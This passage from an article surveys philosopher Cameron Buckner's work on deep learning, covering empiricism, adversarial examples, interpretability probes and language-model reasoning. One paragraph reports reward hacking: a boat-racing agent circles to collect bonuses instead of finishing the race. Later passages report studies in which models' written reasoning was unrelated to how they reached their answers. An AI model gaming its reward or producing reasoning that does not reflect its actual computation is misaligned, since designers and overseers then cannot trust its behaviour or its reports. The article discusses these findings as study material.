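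Chairs had been a test case since the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. When Buckner wrote, several networks could label chairs in a standard set of photographs with 50–70% accuracy, though chairs were the hardest of the set's 20 categories. He also used AlphaGo as evidence. This program from Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. With its search through future moves switched off, its network still won 85% of games against Pachi, one of the strongest earlier programs. AlphaGo received board positions as symbols, so Buckner concluded that this kind of abstraction is not limited to the senses.

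When the University of Houston (2018) announced the article, it said Buckner had concluded that such networks suggest human knowledge comes from experience. His central claim in the article is narrower. He says the networks model one important component of intelligence, and he leaves open whether they could discover highly abstract properties, such as number or logical validity, without additional parts. A nativist, who holds that some specific concepts are inborn, can accept the account of chairs and still think that arithmetic or social understanding needs an innate starting point.

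### Are the networks like brains?

The design of these networks goes back to 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple" cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one position, and "complex" cells that respond to it across a range of positions. They proposed that each complex cell combines signals from many simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1979, and the filters and pooling in today's networks descend from it.

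Later research supported the two patterns of firing but not the two patterns of wiring. The connections vary along a continuum, and the difference in firing seems to arise from how those connections interact with the cells' thresholds. Convolutional networks are therefore based on the two patterns of wiring, the part of Hubel and Wiesel's account that turned out to be wrong.

Buckner replies that a model can explain something without copying all of it. Nobody rejects a theory of grammar because it fails to predict the extra mistakes people make when short of oxygen. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Stinson's notion of a generic mechanism, a general pattern that systems with different details can share. In this case, linear steps that pick out features alternate with nonlinear steps that make the response tolerant of variation. He thinks the evidence makes it likely that the mammalian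 cortex has at least this pattern.

This answers the objection about wiring, but it weakens the claim. Many different models could share such a general pattern, and some may fit the brain better. Buckner himself cites a 2018 study by DiCarlo and others in which networks matched the broad pattern of human judgements but predicted human responses to individual images less accurately than rhesus monkeys did.

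The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues were more sceptical. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about their 2023 article, they found remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects in the way people do. They called for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. A network could match human accuracy by different means, so matching accuracy is not a severe test of similar processing. Sceptics about animal minds had made much the same complaint about experiments in which chimpanzees avoid food a rival can see.

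### The animal debate, repeated about machines

Buckner (2021) himself drew the parallel with animal research in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. He notes that comparative psychologists spent a century learning not to read human qualities into animals, and have recently begun to guard against the opposite bias. AI researchers had examined machines sceptically but had seldom examined the human performance they used as the standard. He thought they were open to anthropofabulation, his 2013 term for the tendency to measure other minds against an inflated picture of our own. The final version of the paper appeared in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in September 2023.

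The article discusses four common criticisms of deep learning, including that networks need far too much data. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has 14 million labelled images, whereas a child seems to learn about a toy from a single encounter. Buckner answers that this comparison undercounts the child's experience. Each new view of the toy may serve as a separate example, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. He estimates that ten minutes with a toy could provide tens of thousands of examples.

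The estimate depends heavily on replay and very brief exposures. He puts the frame rate of human vision at ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes gives 6,000 to 7,200 views, many of them nearly identical. The gap is harder to close in Go. By his figures, AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life, so each of Lee's games would have to count two thousand times to make up the difference.

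Critics also point to adversarial examples, images designed to cause a network to make mistakes. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other adversarial examples look meaningless to people, yet networks label them as objects with high confidence. Buckner observes that the networks had to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas people can usually say that an image looks like nothing in particular. In a 2019 study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, people given a list of labels could predict the networks' choices for such images with high accuracy. People can also say that an inkblot looks like a duck without believing it is one, but the networks had no way to express that difference.

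A third complaint is that nobody can tell why a network reaches its decisions. Buckner replies that people are also bad at explaining their own decisions. In experiments on choice blindness, a participant picks one of several options, and the experimenter secretly hands over a different one. Most participants readily explain why they chose the option they were handed. A person's explanation may therefore sound satisfying without identifying the cause of the decision, and Buckner thinks critics should not assume that a single account of a network's behaviour will both satisfy them and identify the cause.

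The last criticism concerns reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. A network that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle forever collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares it to *Fallout 4* players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for small gains in experience points. He says people conclude only that the designers balanced the game badly, not that these players misunderstood it.

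The players can describe the game's story and play it properly when they want to, so there is plenty of other evidence that they know what the game is about. The boat's behaviour offers no such evidence, which makes the comparison uneven. But the example does show that exploiting a reward is not by itself a sign of failing to understand.

Buckner was not trying to prove that networks think as people do, and he set aside language, causal reasoning, transfer to very different tasks and the ability to form new combinations of ideas. He argued that a fault shared by people and networks is not enough alone to show that the two work differently, or that they work alike. He proposed that researchers compare people and machines on the same task, with the same options and comparable experience, and study human performance as carefully as the machine's. An earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology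 of Artificial Intelligence*, answered only three criticisms but already relied on the lesson from animal research.

### Adversarial examples and the years at Houston and Cambridge

The adversarial examples also led Buckner to a problem about science. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial examples and found that they still classified ordinary images well. The features that fooled networks were apparently real regularities that people do not notice. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether science should use these features. Some might be genuine properties of the world that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect. Others might be artefacts of the method, like the lens flare in a photograph, which can help to predict where the sun was but gives no information about the landscape.

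He connects this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, yet we expect later ones to be green. Goodman's answer relied on the track record of words such as "green" in past predictions. That is little help with a network, which may rely on predictive features that no one has a word for. Buckner called for a theory of artefacts to sort the useful discoveries from the by-products, and published an article on the subject in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year.

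By then deep learning had become the centre of his work at Houston. In 2019 he published an introduction to it for philosophers, whom he criticised for saying almost nothing about it, and in spring 2020 he taught a graduate course on its philosophy. Buckner lists a grant of $139,360 from the US National Science Foundation for 2020–2021, titled "Understanding Deep Neural Networks". He was a visiting fellow at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in summer 2019. The pandemic delayed a second visit, planned for 2020, until 2022, when he was finishing his book.

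### *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*

In the book, which Oxford University Press published in 2023, Buckner extends the argument from perception to memory, imagination, attention and social cognition, and defends a form of empiricism that allows a good deal of innate structure. He had pointed out in 2018 that a mind with no capacity to remember, attend or learn would gain nothing from experience. He therefore accepts innate faculties that are domain-general, meaning that they serve many subjects, but not innate knowledge of objects, numbers or other people. He calls this design a domain-general modular architecture, or DoGMA. New Books Network, introducing an interview about the book, places the design between a blank slate and a mind with separate innate faculties for particular subjects. The book draws on the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina and the French philosopher Sophie de Grouchy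 as well as Hume.

In the Brain Inspired interview, Buckner said that empiricists had already mostly won. Jerry Fodor once held that every simple concept is innate, whereas the popular "core knowledge" theory posits only a few innate concepts, such as object, agent and number. Buckner still thought the remaining dispute was worth settling by experiment. He also rejected the charge that deep learning is a return to behaviourism. His own design has several inner faculties working together, which a strict behaviourist would not accept.

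Dan Weiskopf questioned whether networks can supply one of these faculties, imagination, at a session on the book in March 2024. In his published comments, *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), he takes up two of Fodor's challenges to Hume. One is to explain how the thought of a bell brings on the thought of food in a mind that has associated bells with food. Buckner had appealed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones. Weiskopf answers that such a network can turn the general idea of a bell into a picture of a bell, but that this doesn't explain how the mind gets from bells to food. He seems right, but he also notes that Fodor himself described a neural-network solution to the problem, so the objection applies more to Buckner's choice of network than to networks in general.

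The other challenge is to explain how the mind combines familiar ideas in new ways. Buckner had been impressed by DALL-E and similar programs, which make pictures from written descriptions. Weiskopf cites tests of CLIP, a model that links images with text and that several of these programs used. CLIP matched pictures to phrases like "red cube" more than 92% of the time. For phrases where word order matters, such as "cube behind cylinder", its accuracy was 26.8% on combinations from its training and zero on new ones. In another study, people judged that only 22.2% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched descriptions of how things were arranged or what they were doing to one another.

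These figures come from models of the early 2020s, but Weiskopf has an argument that does not depend on them. An empiricist who wants to explain human imagination must use training data that resemble what people experience, a requirement Buckner discusses in the book. Later programs that produce better pictures would not meet this requirement if engineers had adjusted the training data until the errors went away. In *Black Boxes*, Buckner had called it an open empirical question whether networks could form new combinations as people do. To answer it in favour of his empiricism, he needs a network that learns to do so from roughly the experience a person has.

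## The move to Florida and the work on language models

In 2024 Buckner became professor and Cronin Chair at the University of Florida. He had spoken to the university's working group on AI ethics and policy in April 2023. That October, the university advertised for a full professor in the philosophy and ethics of AI, to start on 16 August 2024. Applicants needed an established research record in the field and the ability to contribute to the university's AI initiative, which spans many departments. Florida did not mention the chair in its advertisement, but the rank, department and start year match Buckner's appointment.

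His University of Florida profile lists two courses, "Ethics, Data, and Technology" and "Nativism and Empiricism in Artificial Intelligence". The second title also roughly describes his 2023 book.

Buckner also supervises a postdoctoral researcher, Phillip H. Kieval, who has a doctorate in history and philosophy of science from Cambridge. Kieval studies how a network's design constrains what it learns to represent, and how those constraints affect whether its generalisations are reliable. In 2026 the university advertised a one-year post, *Postdoctoral Associate in Philosophy and Ethics of AI*, to work on Buckner's projects from 16 August. The university wanted someone to study explainability, interpretability or the use of machine learning to model human cognition, and offered access to its supercomputer, HiPerGator.

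### Old disputes about language and thought

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely token and adding it to the text. Companies turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

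Buckner's main collaborator on these models is Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Macquarie University in Australia and now at Oxford. In January 2024 the two released the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, on how the models revive older debates about neural networks. Millière was also one of the commentators at the March session on Buckner's book. The second part followed in May and, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, concentrates on newer questions, especially what researchers can learn by intervening on a model's internal states.

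They returned to both sets of questions in a survey that *Philosophy Compass* published on 9 June 2026. In 2024, Buckner listed a short book on generative AI as under contract for the Cambridge Elements series, but it does not appear to have come out yet.

One of the revived debates concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. It explains why anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either cannot explain this ability or can do so only by reproducing a traditional symbolic system. Researchers now test networks for this ability by withholding certain combinations during training. A network might be trained on sentences in which a word appears only as a subject, then tested on sentences in which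 it is an object.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that standard transformers, the design behind nearly all recent language models, do almost perfectly when familiar words appear in new places within familiar structures. In a 2022 study, they failed almost completely on new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced part of this failure to quirks in the test's notation, and the networks improved markedly once the researchers removed those quirks. Still, near-perfect success on one kind of recombination does not show that a network has a general ability to recombine what it has learned.

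The dispute over language acquisition bears more directly on Buckner's empiricism. Many grammars fit the sentences a child hears, yet children settle on the right one without making the mistakes that the others would produce. Nativists infer that children are born with some constraints specific to grammar. Millière and Buckner think language models undermine a stronger claim, that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle. In one 2025 experiment, networks trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still made the two agree when many words came between them. But large models learn from vastly more words than a child hears, so they don't refute the nativist argument about children. Small models trained on data closer to a child's experience would be a better test of it.

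A third dispute is about grounding. Someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary in that language would go from word to word without reaching the things the words are about, and a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. One answer draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names, which holds that a speaker who knows almost nothing about a person can still refer to them, because the speaker's use of the name goes back through other speakers to the person. A model's words might refer through its training text in the same way. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Some philosophers reply that repetition is enough. Better-performing models won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what reference requires.

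Experiments are more useful for studying world models, which are internal representations that preserve a domain's structure and guide a system's behavior. A model that writes sensibly about a game might have a world model of it, or might just have learned which moves tend to follow which.

### Changing a network from the inside

Good answers alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A student who has found the answer key online can pass an exam without understanding the subject, and a language model's training text may contain the exam. Millière and Buckner also reject the opposite inference, that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. They call this the redescription fallacy. Like judging a model by its answers alone, it ignores what happens inside the model.

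To answer it, Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, recommend experiments that change a network's internal states. The chapter is due to appear in a collection edited by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Take a model completing "The keys to the cabinet…". It should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether it represents the subject as plural, a researcher can proceed as follows:

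1. Find a candidate state. The researcher records the network's activity on many sentences and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information.
2. Change the state. The researcher removes or reverses the information about number and leaves the rest of the activity as it was.
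3. Compare the behaviour with the prediction. If the model was using the information, removing it should make the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, and reversing it should produce "is".

The first step alone is not enough. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

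To see how the second step works, suppose the activity consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the probe reads only the first, where positive means plural and negative means singular. Changing the activity to (0, 4) erases the subject's grammatical number, and changing it to (−3, 4) makes it singular. In general, if the probe reads along a direction **w** of length one, erasing the information from an activity **h** gives **h** − (**h**·**w**)**w**. A real network may store the same information along several directions, so researchers train another probe on what remains, erase the information it reads, and repeat. In 2022, when one group erased grammatical number in broadly this way, the model became worse at agreement.

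The best-known application to world models is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover the contents of each square from its activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the network recorded squares as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than simply as black or white, so the coding switched with every turn. When the researchers changed an empty square to one of the current player's, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

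This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any damage can make a network perform worse. Here the researchers predicted which new moves the network would favour, and those moves made no sense given the actual game.

A positive result of this kind shows that a state carries certain information and that the network uses it, but not that the state can misrepresent, as a representation must be able to do. Showing that requires a theory of what the state is supposed to indicate. In the chapter, Millière and Buckner listed the capacity to misrepresent as a third criterion alongside carrying and using information. In the 2026 article, they accept a point from David Chalmers and treat errors as a further check, available only to someone who already has such a theory. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can see whether the probe reads "plural", change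 the state to "singular", and check whether the model then produces a singular verb. If it does, misrepresentation probably caused the error.

In most of the theories they discuss, a state's content depends on what evolution or training selected the state to do. An endnote mentions Buckner's own forward-looking theory, in which content depends on how an agent would correct its errors. Anyone who accepts that theory would also need to know how the network would continue to learn, which a test on fixed connections can't show.

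Later researchers found that the Othello network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, so the result does not show a unified understanding of the game. Millière and Buckner also know of no evidence that the network plays out future moves to choose the best one. The network was also only a toy model. For large models, researchers have turned to a method that automatically picks out millions of candidate features, including one in Anthropic's Claude that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in several languages. Millière and Buckner welcome this method, but a feature's label can be plausible and still wrong, and they warn that there is no agreed way to tell whether such features take part in the model's computations.

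More recent results suggest that language models can contain general procedures without following them reliably. In a 2025 study, a model had an internal circuit for solving syllogisms on any topic. But when a valid conclusion was hard to believe, the model's factual knowledge could override the circuit, causing mistakes similar to those people make.

### Inner speech for machines

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes using language models to give a larger system something like inner speech, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Inner Speech* describes as "the silent conversation with the self that many people report". The system would have separate components for perception, memory and action. The essay is a chapter of Oxford University Press's *Communicating with AI* (2026), which a bookseller listed for release in late September.

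Buckner starts with a disagreement between two developmental psychologists. Jean Piaget regarded young children's habit of talking to themselves as immature conversation that they outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it became a tool for thinking. A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep the steps in order, then mutter it, and finally say it silently. Some evidence from adults supports Vygotsky. People who have to repeat sentences while orienting themselves become worse at combining the geometry of their surroundings with other cues. But people who report little inner speech can still reason. In one study they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one useful strategy among several.

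A machine might benefit in some of the same ways. Sentences can keep a plan stable over many steps, carry information between components that use different formats, and combine familiar actions into new goals. In Google's Inner Monologue system, from 2022, one component described the scene in front of a robot, another reported whether an action had succeeded, and a language model planned the next step. All of them added their output to a shared text in English. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason for the failure, the system proposed finding a lighter one.

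Another system, Tree of Thoughts (2023), had GPT-4 write out several possible next steps, judge them and abandon the bad ones. One test was a game in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a player can take 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The system solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4 without it solved 7.3%. Developers have since trained leading models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner note that these models consistently do better on reasoning tasks than models without this training.

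However, the model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote. Buckner discusses a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. With the filler, models reached 94–100% accuracy on two sets of artificial problems that they had failed without it. Since the dots contain no argument, they seem to have helped by giving the network more steps in which to compute. According to Millière and Buckner, studies from 2025 found that the logical validity of a model's written steps could be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer was correct, and that training on invalid or even nonsensical steps sometimes gave better results.

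Buckner takes the filler experiment as a hint that "um" and pauses might also have a hidden function in human thought. For his own proposal, it matters more whether anything else in the system depends on the words. A single model can write one thing and compute another, but if a robot's controls receive only the planner's sentence, what the sentence says affects what the robot does. Researchers could check this by rewriting a step and seeing whether the action changes as it should, much as they check internal states. Even if it does, Buckner leaves open whether the sentences would count as steps in reasoning without further components to monitor and regulate them.

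In the proposal, Buckner also calls speculation about the intelligence, rationality or sentience of language models themselves "misplaced", because a pure language model blends the words of millions of people and has no stable memories, goals or feelings of its own. A chatbot may write an angry reply to an insult, but deleting the insult from the text leaves no trace of anger. Buckner is describing models such as GPT-3 and concedes that the description may not fit later versions.

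In June 2023 Buckner gave a talk at Bochum called "Artificial consciousness worth studying in LLMs". In the 2026 article, Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but they see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these experts think consciousness depends on the workings of a living body. Others think a machine could be conscious but that transformers lack important features, such as internal feedback loops. Engineers might add those features, but Millière and Buckner note that this would not make conscious AI desirable.
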